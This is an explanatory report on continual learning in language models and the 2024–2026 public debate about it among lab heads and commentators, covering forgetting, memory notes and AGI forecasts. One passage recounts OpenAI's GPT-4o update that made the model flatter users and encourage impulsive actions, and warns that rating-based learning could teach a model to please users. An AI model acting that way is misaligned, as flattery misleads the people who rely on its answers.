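# What the heads of frontier AI labs have said about continual learning, 2024–2026

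## How language models learn, and what "continual learning" means

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning after its developer has released it, and to retain what it learns from one session to the next without losing earlier abilities. People learn this way all their lives, but the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly do not, because their learning largely stops when training ends. Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies disagreed in public about how much this matters, and in particular about whether anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, without first giving models this ability. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as learning.

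### From pretraining to replacement

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. With text, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch of examples, an algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming skill end up in the weights as a by-product. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

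Post-training comes next. Some of it is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen example answers. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, its attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

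Once the company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, and every customer uses the same ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the news outlet Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Some months later the company releases a newer model and the cycle repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who keep systems current without repeating pretraining, through further fine-tuning and links to databases of recent facts, so Transformer overstates the case when it describes the cycle as retraining on everything old plus everything new. Whether the developer retrains or fine-tunes, it decides when the weights change and on what data.

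Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, is one exception. In March 2026 it described training its coding model on users' interactions with the model and producing a new version every five hours.

### One correction, three places to keep it

Suppose an accountant asks a model on Monday to sort a client's payments. The model misfiles those coded "NR" because it takes the code to mean "non-refundable". The accountant explains that at this firm NR means "not reconciled", and that a colleague has to see such payments first. The model files them correctly for the rest of the conversation. How much of this carries over when the accountant opens a new conversation on Tuesday?

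On Monday the correction was in the context window, the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. The model used it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Transformer credits OpenAI's GPT-3 with the first demonstration, in 2020. The model keeps the data it needs for this in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"). For each token in the window, the network computes and stores two lists of numbers at every layer: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which carries content. To produce a new token, the network compares a query computed from the current token with the stored keys and blends the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The accountant's explanation can therefore affect every later line of the model's output. But the cache grows with each token, and chip memory is limited. In January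 2026 the longest windows held one to two million tokens. A new conversation starts without the old one's cache, so on Tuesday, unless something else preserves the correction, the model files NR payments as non-refundable again.

A second place to keep information is a note outside the model. The chat software may have saved a line such as "At this firm NR means not reconciled", and on Tuesday it puts that line into the context window before the accountant types anything. The labs market this as memory. Transformer compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Only what went into the note carries over, so if the note doesn't mention the colleague, the model won't either. Larger stores work similarly. The software searches them and copies the relevant pieces into the window, where they still have to fit.

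The third place to store what a model learns is its weights. If the developer had trained the model on Monday's conversation overnight, and the training had worked, the model would sort the payments correctly on Tuesday without a note. One way to do this is self-distillation, which trains the model to answer without the explanation as it did when the explanation was in its context. But all customers share the weights, and at some other firm NR does mean non-refundable. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each customer a small separate set of weights. The usual technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds thin trainable layers to the model and leaves its own weights frozen. Transformer compares these layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

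*Cortex* (October 2026) turns the Monday and Tuesday comparison into a measurement. Its "context gap" is how much better a model does with a piece of information in its window than without it. If the gap is positive, the model has a memory failure, meaning it can use the information but loses the benefit once the information is gone. If the model does badly either way, it may have a capability failure. The accountant's Tuesday problem is a memory failure, which a saved note can fix. A note would not help a model that could not sort the payments even with the explanation in its window.

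### Catastrophic forgetting

The best-known obstacle to writing every useful correction into the weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights change to fit new material. Researchers have known of it since the late 1980s. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many facts and tasks. Training on new examples adjusts those weights to improve performance on those examples, and ordinary training includes no penalty for getting worse at other things.

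*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a small network of two million weights, trained on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With standard training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the network learned each new one.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the accountant's case. Researchers from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley taught a 1.3-billion-weight model a thousand trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA. It fell by 11% with the team's own method, which gives the model a large bank of memory slots and changes only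 the few that a new fact activates far more than ordinary text does.

Despite these alarming figures, developers put every commercial model through several rounds of training without wrecking it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method, counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that today's training pipelines would not work if forgetting were as severe in large models as in the tiny networks of older research. It attributes much of this resilience to size and pretraining.

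The evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues generally found that they do. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports no such benefit for supervised fine-tuning on science questions, where models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all got worse at old skills as they learned the new one.

A fairly simple remedy, called replay, mixes old material in with the new. Marek and colleagues had the model itself generate the old material, by sampling text that resembles its training data. They then minimised a sum, L_total = L_downstream + λ·L_replay. The first term measures error on the new task, the second measures how far the model has drifted on the replayed text, and λ sets how much the drift counts. This removed forgetting entirely in the four-task experiment, and almost entirely in a one-billion-weight Llama model learning Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.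 It could not prevent forgetting in a very small network that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, which was near its capacity and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

The difference between the good and bad results is probably due mostly to the training data. A developer preparing a new version trains on large, varied, carefully chosen data and can test the result. Conversations arrive one at a time, each about something narrow, so training on them is much closer to training on the thousand trivia facts. Forgetting therefore looks manageable for a company that retrains in batches, but much less so for a model that changes after every chat.

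Besides forgetting, a model that learned from every conversation would risk learning from users who are wrong or malicious. Transformer notes that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on all feedback. Honest feedback can also mislead. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update's training included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, highlighted OpenAI's judgement that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

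That was an ordinary batch update, and it was released with the fault even though staff had tried it out first. If a model changed with every chat, there would be no time to test each change before it took effect. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a related worry that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests done beforehand may no longer be valid.

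### Three tests, and a fourth in dispute

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike propose a definition that matches most of what people in this debate seem to mean. It has three criteria, each a matter of degree: the change persists, it brings new knowledge or ability from little experience, and old abilities survive. The second criterion concerns sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. A model should need only one explanation of "NR", as a new clerk does.

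By these tests, the accountant's assistant with its saved note has learned something, though not much. The change persists, it took one correction, and nothing else got worse. Over six months in the same office, a clerk would learn much more, such as which clients' books tend to go wrong and what to look at first, and much of that is hard to put in a note. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* finds current models weakest at learning that builds on earlier learning. It compares them with mathematicians, who learn a new concept faster because they have already learned hundreds of others.

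People disagree about a fourth test, whether the model's weights have to change. Transformer takes the strict view that learning, at its core, means updating the weights, so a system that consults notes has not learned. Many researchers use the term more broadly. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) applies "continual learning" to a model that keeps the same weights while its prompts and written skills change. *Panini* (2026) counts learning both with and without weight updates, and argues that the two work best together.

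*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) allows any kind of update and compares eight methods on one model with eight billion weights. In one experiment, the model had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions, and biology. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions raised the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, which shows that forgetting can occur even when the weights stay fixed. Only one method finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. It changes the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version. The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings. This evidence comes from a single small model, and a stronger one might make better use of its instructions.

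So two people can agree on everything an assistant does and still disagree on whether continual learning is "solved". Someone who counts notes and long context windows may think a system that keeps good notes has mostly solved it, while someone who requires the model's weights to change will see no progress.

Speakers often use "long-term memory", "online learning" and "learning on the job" to mean more or less the same thing. "Long-term memory" stresses persistence, and "learning on the job" implies that a model should improve as a worker does over weeks or months in a job. "Online" also has a separate technical meaning. In "online reinforcement learning", the model generates its own training attempts as training proceeds, which can all happen before release.

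By January 2026, people had taken three positions on continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treated it as a major missing piece of general intelligence in June 2025, as did Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the summer of 2025 that he thought the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI could advance very far without a separate breakthrough in continual learning.

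## Dwarkesh Patel's argument and how it reached the lab heads

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers and company heads on his podcast. He acknowledges that he is not a researcher. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that language models could not yet replace most office workers because they do not get better at a job by doing it. Within about six months, several of the best-known people in AI had discussed the question, two of them on his podcast.

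### From "memory" to learning on the job

In 2024 and early 2025, people at the labs often described the gap as a memory problem. According to Transformer, Google Research's Titans design of December 2024 gives a model a "neural long-term memory module", a small network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. The main model stays frozen. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, a podcast interview from before the essay, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed Claude's painful progress through a Pokémon game. Each new model got further, and the main limitation seemed to be how well it could use a memory system.

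Patel came to care about AI's failure to improve with practice, which the word "memory" makes sound like a storage problem. On 28 March 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), he was blaming AI's small economic impact on unreliable agents, and he expected a major lab's model designed for operating computers to fix this. Two months later, he considered the lack of learning the main problem.

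### The June 2025 essay

Patel published *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* on 2 June 2025. He had probably spent over a hundred hours by then building small language-model tools for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post, and write essays with him a passage at a time. These are short, text-only tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the models didn't improve from there.

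Patel's argument starts from the claim that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. His video editors, for example, became very good by noticing many little things about what he and his audience liked.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but doubted that learning was usually what held models back. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt pointed out that AI agents could not yet match programmers who had only three hours for a task, and that they typically failed because they were bad agents or got confused. Three hours leaves little room for learning on the job, so this was a good objection in June 2025. But it is about which obstacles come first. As agents manage longer tasks,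 more of their remaining mistakes will involve things a worker learns over months.

Patel's next complaint is that nobody can coach a model. A user can keep rewriting its standing instructions, but Patel found that this didn't make it improve anything like an employee would. When he rejected a model's bad paragraphs and showed it his own versions, it began to make good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. He did not think reinforcement learning would solve this, because someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of an editor's job. A model might one day invent its own exercises in response to its boss's feedback, but Patel thought this sounded really hard.

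Greenblatt thought Patel overstated the difference between how people and models learn. He guessed that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is not so different from RL. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when they are also optimising for a good verdict, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably be enough for Patel's podcast chores, but that no company had yet made this easy to use. Mowshowitz suggested that, if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose are enough to teach the model his style, Patel could simply put a curated set of them into the context window at the start of every session.

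Greenblatt's reply seriously weakens the claim that there is "no obvious way" to fit continual learning into current models. It weakens the complaint about coaching less, because a boss who gives one piece of feedback and has to wait for a thousand more examples will still feel that the feedback had no effect.

### The saxophone

Patel argues that leaving notes for its next session is no substitute for a model's learning from experience. He compares it to a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel had seen a milder version of this problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,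 which summarises a long session to make room for more. Afterwards, the tool would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

He still held this view in August 2026. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he extended his example to an infinite line of students who could write to one another, and argued that no text they could produce would let the next beginner play well on the first try.

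Mowshowitz doubted this. He replied that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, and can come with tools and programs. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, any number of times. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program to make a robot play the saxophone more or less perfectly. For the lost optimisation, he proposed leaving a comment in the code to explain why it is there, as human programmers do. Models have also become better at using notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a stray note about an apple, which Claude ignored and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought up.

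The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing takes bodily skill and his students are complete beginners. A language model reading notes on one firm's bookkeeping has already learned a great deal of accountancy in pretraining, so it is more like a trained saxophonist, who would learn a good deal from notes on a new band's arrangements. Patel acknowledges that summaries work better in software engineering, where nearly everything is text. The analogy shows that some skills can't be conveyed in notes, but not how much office work depends on such skills.

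### Office work, the video editor and 2032

Patel concluded from this that most office jobs would survive for some time. He thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was answering Bricken, who had said on the podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on each kind of office task to automate that work within five years. Patel doubted that data alone would be enough. A model could already do a rough job of rewriting his transcripts, but it could not learn his preferences over time, so he still paid a person to do it.

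Mowshowitz replied that businesses would reorganise their work around what models can do, rather than give up on them because they fit badly into jobs designed for people. He also thought Patel was forgetting how much it costs to train people, since many employees lose their employer money for years and few firms had invested anything like that in an AI system. Nathan Lambert went further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that the lack of continual learning does not matter for the course AI is already on. In his opinion, existing models already amount to AGI.

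Some of this doesn't address Patel's argument, which was about whether an AI system can hold down a job. An economy could change enormously even if no AI system can do that.

Patel illustrated his standard with an AI video editor. Six months after he hired it, it should understand his preferences, his channel and what works with his audience as deeply as a human editor would, and be able to act on that understanding. To pass, AI must learn as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar job, and Patel gave even odds of this by 2032. He saw no obvious route, but noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier and that a lot can happen in seven years. He also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both.

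Patel's estimate of 2032 was the middle of a very wide distribution, and he considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough to justify preparing for it now. He also expected the change to be drastic when it came, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned, which people cannot do. That might produce something like a superintelligence even without further improvements to the algorithms.

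### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted nearly everything in the essay but expected human-like learning much sooner, with even odds of it arriving by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reprinted his reasoning. Kokotajlo expected AI to become better at programming than any human in early 2028, a milestone he thought roughly matched Patel's tax test. Work on new algorithms would then speed up, AI would automate AI research completely, and progress would get faster again. An invention that seems likely to arrive in 2032 at the normal pace would then arrive later in 2028.

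In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers at first achieve continual learning simply by fine-tuning their models again every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. A better method takes over partway through 2027. Cursor's constantly retrained coding model looks rather like the earlier stage of frequent fine-tuning, applied to one narrow product.

Patel most needed to answer this reply, because it starts from his own account of what models lack. The dispute is over whether AI systems that cannot learn like people could still work out how to build ones that can. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, generally expected longer timelines but had a similar doubt about this obstacle. It looked to him like the kind of limitation that lasts until somebody discovers a trick, and he gave the example of using RL to train models to reason step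 by step.

### The argument spreads

The June essay topped the most-liked list on Patel's site, well ahead of his interviews. Amodei gave his more optimistic view that summer. Patel also argued for what he called "lifetime" learning when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in October 2025. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* describes Patel as very attached to the idea that this differs in an important way from what RL does. Ilya Sutskever came on the show on 25 November and agreed that the gap was major. By early December Patel was quoting Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying it would be "game set match" for whoever fully solved the problem.

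It is hard to say how much of this was Patel's doing. Researchers had studied continual learning for decades and had conferences devoted to it. At one of these, CoLLAS 2025, the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) began by noting that researchers often call it a major missing component of modern AI. Patel seems to have added a version of the argument that anyone who has trained a new colleague can follow, and he had regular access to the lab heads. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on how close a solution may be, cites him right after noting that continual learning often tops researchers' lists of what is missing.

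### December 2025: what the labs pay for

On 2 December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on the labs' spending. The labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build RL environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon pick up such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might need before they start work.

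Patel illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist had mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel did not dispute that, but he argued that each lab prepares its slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this one. Nobody will build a training pipeline for each task, he said, and human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

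The labs are clearly spending on RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), co-written by the industry analyst Dylan Patel, found them "laser focused" on increasing the computing power they put into it. The inference from this spending to when they expect AGI is weaker. It may simply be cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately at every company. Dwarkesh Patel concedes this for common tools like browsers, though he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A lab also has to sell something in the meantime. One that expected human-like learners in 2028 could still make good money in 2026 from a model that knows Excel, so its spending is better evidence of its plans for the next few products than of when it expects AGI.

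In the December essay, Patel also answered the argument that automated researchers will find the algorithm behind general intelligence. He compared it to the old joke about the shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. People have looked for that algorithm for the better part of a century, and he thought it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed. He added that a lab that only wanted an automated researcher would not need to teach its models to make consultants' slides.

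One commenter, arguing from *AI 2027*, replied that the automated researchers would need only to speed up ordinary research, without any special insight. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, a few years of progress followed by a large acceleration could shorten the remaining 5 to 15 years to 1 to 3. The commenter also suggested considering a whole population of AI agents instead of a single one. The population might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a new job, but tens of thousands of copies could gather that data and still learn the job sooner than a person would. This would not apply to some tasks, such as winning a war, which nobody can attempt a thousand times in parallel.

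The commenter's logic seems stronger than Patel's, because a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. Whether the acceleration would be that large is a separate question, which Patel's joke doesn't address.

Patel's own forecast had hardly changed. He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought human-level continual learning was perhaps another five to ten years away.

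### The 2026 essay: back to the weights

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel begins with the case against his own view. The labs are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will make them general problem solvers. Models do need vastly more examples than people during training, but a lab can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. On this argument, how well a model learns within a session is what matters, and this keeps improving. If employees take six months to become useful, perhaps six months of work will one day fit into the context window, and nobody will have to change the weights.

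Patel doubts that the training will generalise so far, because progress in computer use had been slower than in programming even though success at computer use is easy to check. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A lab can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon will block a thousand agents trying to use its checkout. Labs can build imitation websites, and Patel expects this to solve much of the problem once models are good enough to build the imitations themselves. But no one can replay an election, a court case or the first five years of a company, so a learner in such fields has to get by on a few real attempts. As further evidence, he cites a remark by Amodei about models degrading at context lengths longer than those they trained on, though he admits that he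 may be reading too much into it.

Patel says that even if the bet pays off and models become brilliant within a session, what they learn will be wasted unless it returns to the weights. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users. This work does almost nothing to improve the models, even though they are exposed to the real mistakes and unwritten rules of a workplace only when they are in use. He also argues, with some storage arithmetic, that the KV cache can't keep growing with every new thing a model learns. He thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions and forgetting most of the detail.

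Patel acknowledges that training needs a lot of data, and that one user's week provides very little. Systems that already learn in use get around this by learning the same thing from all their users. Cursor's Tab feature, for example, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users in this way, so he sees sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems. One remedy he discusses is self-distillation. Another, much more speculative, is "dreaming", in which the model builds a simulation of the user's work and practises in it. He compares this with the game-playing program EfficientZero, though an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game. EfficientZero plays dozens of imagined games for each real step, so with two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game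 it would probably beat a human beginner.

In Patel's sketch of late 2027, an AI works beside someone for a full week, then the person gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the shared base model absorbs what the AI learned. The model gets better at tasks similar to those it trained on, then at tasks similar to those, and before long most of its improvement comes from use. This process depends heavily on the user's rating. Ratings of that kind contributed to the problems with OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update, and a week of work gives a model plenty of time to learn how to please the user.

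In February 2026, Mowshowitz responded to the claim about weights by pointing out that labs release a better model every few months, so anyone who trains private knowledge into the weights has to repeat the training for each new model or keep using an older one. He expected written skills and context to be good enough, and thought this would be clear within the year.

Patel's own position had shifted by this point. In December he had written of an algorithm that people had failed to find for most of a century; now he thought there were many workable ideas and that the architecture was probably not the bottleneck. He had also changed his mind about who would benefit. In December he expected that the first lab to make progress would not gain a runaway lead, because rivals would soon copy the method and no earlier supposed advantage of this kind had ended competition. In August 2026 he predicted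 that being ahead would become more and more valuable, since the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Customers would find it hard to leave, because switching would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Labs would also feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June, a delay that under continual learning would have meant losing four months of experience.

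## Required and not yet solved: Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, began saying in late 2025 that continual learning was one of the abilities AI needs to count as AGI. In January 2026 he said the problem remained unsolved. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, seems to have told investors much the same in May 2026. Liang, much like Patel, considers what an AI would need to replace an employee, while Hassabis compares AI with the whole human mind, a much harder standard to meet.

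Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist before he went into AI. McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, recounts how Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis did his doctoral research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories, and he still explains AI's shortcomings by comparing it with the brain.

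### From "long-term memory" to "continual learning"

In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis said that models lacked "reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory", among other things. Hierarchical planning means splitting a distant goal into nearer ones, and those into steps. He also found models too uneven, and thought they were a long way from inventing their own scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a program that could play Go like a world champion could have invented the game. He nevertheless thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

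By the end of that year he had changed his wording and named continual learning, online learning and long-term planning as abilities that AI still lacked, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of one of his interviews. He now expected AGI in five to ten years and thought it would take one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

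Continual learning is a bigger requirement than long-term memory, and Hassabis seems to regard them as separate problems, since he listed memory and continual learning side by side in January and May 2026. His vocabulary changed in the months after Patel's essay, which may have influenced him, although he traces DeepMind's work on continual learning back to its game-playing programs.

### The case at Davos

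Hassabis explained his position in a live interview at Davos in January 2026, which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed that he meant all of them. He said solving a hard conjecture in mathematics would not be enough, because great mathematicians also come up with the conjectures. An AGI would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and found a new kind of art, as Picasso did. He also included physical skill, and thought robots were still far from matching athletes.

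Kantrowitz suggested that people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done these things. He reserved "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer is fair, but no one person has been both Einstein and Picasso, so his standard is what human brains can do collectively.

Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. "When we say general, we mean general learning," he said. On this view, a general system is one that can acquire new knowledge in any field.

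Kantrowitz then told Hassabis that models have a "goldfish brain" because they can look things up but the underlying model doesn't change. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, a news report on the interview, gives the impression that the phrase was Hassabis's own. Hassabis agreed, saying that models learn during training "but we would love them to learn out in the wild". He described Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had released the week before, as baby steps. He wanted something deeper than having a user's data in the context window, which "actually changes the model over time", and said nobody had solved that yet.

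This is close to the strict view that learning means changing the weights. But Hassabis said only that one would "ideally" have a model that changes, and he was agreeing with Kantrowitz's description. He did not say that a system that learned equally well by other means would fail to be AGI.

He was also less certain that new breakthroughs were needed than that abilities were missing. He thought "maybe" one or two more were necessary, and he expected them to concern continual learning, better memory, long-term planning, and context windows that keep only what is important, as the brain does. He thought scaling up existing methods might still be enough, but if pushed, he would bet on needing something new. Either way, he was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

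Hassabis pointed to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, as a clue to how a solution might look. Each round of games produced data that improved the network, which then played the next round. He hoped to combine such methods with today's large models, but conceded that games are much easier than the "messy real world". A game of Go has a clear winner, and Go is as "grindable", in Patel's sense, as a task can be. The programs show that a network can keep improving from its own experience for a long time, but they offer little help with learning from a few examples. They also offer little help with keeping old skills while learning new ones, since DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game.

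### A shorter forecast

A month later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis named three gaps: continual learning, planning over years, and consistency. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his complaint that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still slip on elementary problems phrased a certain way. He wanted systems to "continually learn online from experience", to learn from the context they are in, and perhaps to adapt to each user's situation and tasks. These are different abilities, and learning online from experience is much the hardest to achieve.

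In New Delhi, Hassabis also proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that existing AI systems clearly could not do this.

According to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese digest of two interviews he gave in May, Hassabis compared million-token context windows to a repair with sticky tape. Live video, he said, fills a million tokens in about 20 minutes. At that rate, an assistant watching an eight-hour working day would need about 24 million. He thought AI needed something like the hippocampus, which helps the brain replay the day's experiences during sleep and consolidate what it learned from them. DeepMind had already borrowed this idea for DQN, its early Atari-playing program, which stored past moves and trained on them again later. Researchers use related replay methods to counter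 forgetting.

According to the same digest, Hassabis now gave even odds on whether AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs or none. In January he had leaned towards needing them. In April he had also called computing power the biggest bottleneck, which suggests that he didn't see a missing idea as the main obstacle.

His estimates of when AGI would arrive changed more than once.

| Date | Hassabis's estimate | Years this implies |
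|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Late 2025 | five to ten years | about 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The last three come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview Hassabis gave to the *Wall Street Journal* in October. His estimates shortened through 2026, but they had lengthened during 2025, and the October figure overlaps with the one from January 2025. He has also given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the "five to ten years" he gave in January 2026. The individual numbers are therefore probably quite rough, although the change between January and October 2026 is too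 large to dismiss as loose wording.

Hassabis probably did not drop the requirement. 澎湃新闻's account does not mention continual learning, but in October he still defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he had earlier made learning part of what "general" means. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome, and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) names consistent thinking and original ideas as the things that should set AGI apart from current models.

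It is harder to see why he became so much more optimistic, since his list of unsolved problems had hardly changed. One reason, according to 澎湃新闻, is the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also leads. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that, on the hardest combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules, its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model of how molecules fit together. This is impressive, but a specialised chemistry tool has little bearing on whether a general model can learn from experience.

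### Vinyals and memory in files

Oriol Vinyals, then a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, discussed the same gap on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. He spoke the day after Google's I/O conference, and Metacast's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026) dates the episode to 22 May 2026. According to Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, Vinyals thought that many people seven years earlier would have called the models of 2026 AGI. By the standards of 2026, he thought the most important missing piece was the ability to keep learning from real experience.

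According to the notes for the Unsupervised Learning episode *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, Vinyals believes that AGI "in some meaningful sense may already be here". This is compatible with the Chinese summary if the meaning of AGI shifts as models improve, but it makes his position looser than Hassabis's. Vinyals considered learning from experience very important but did not insist that everyone use one fixed definition of AGI that includes it.

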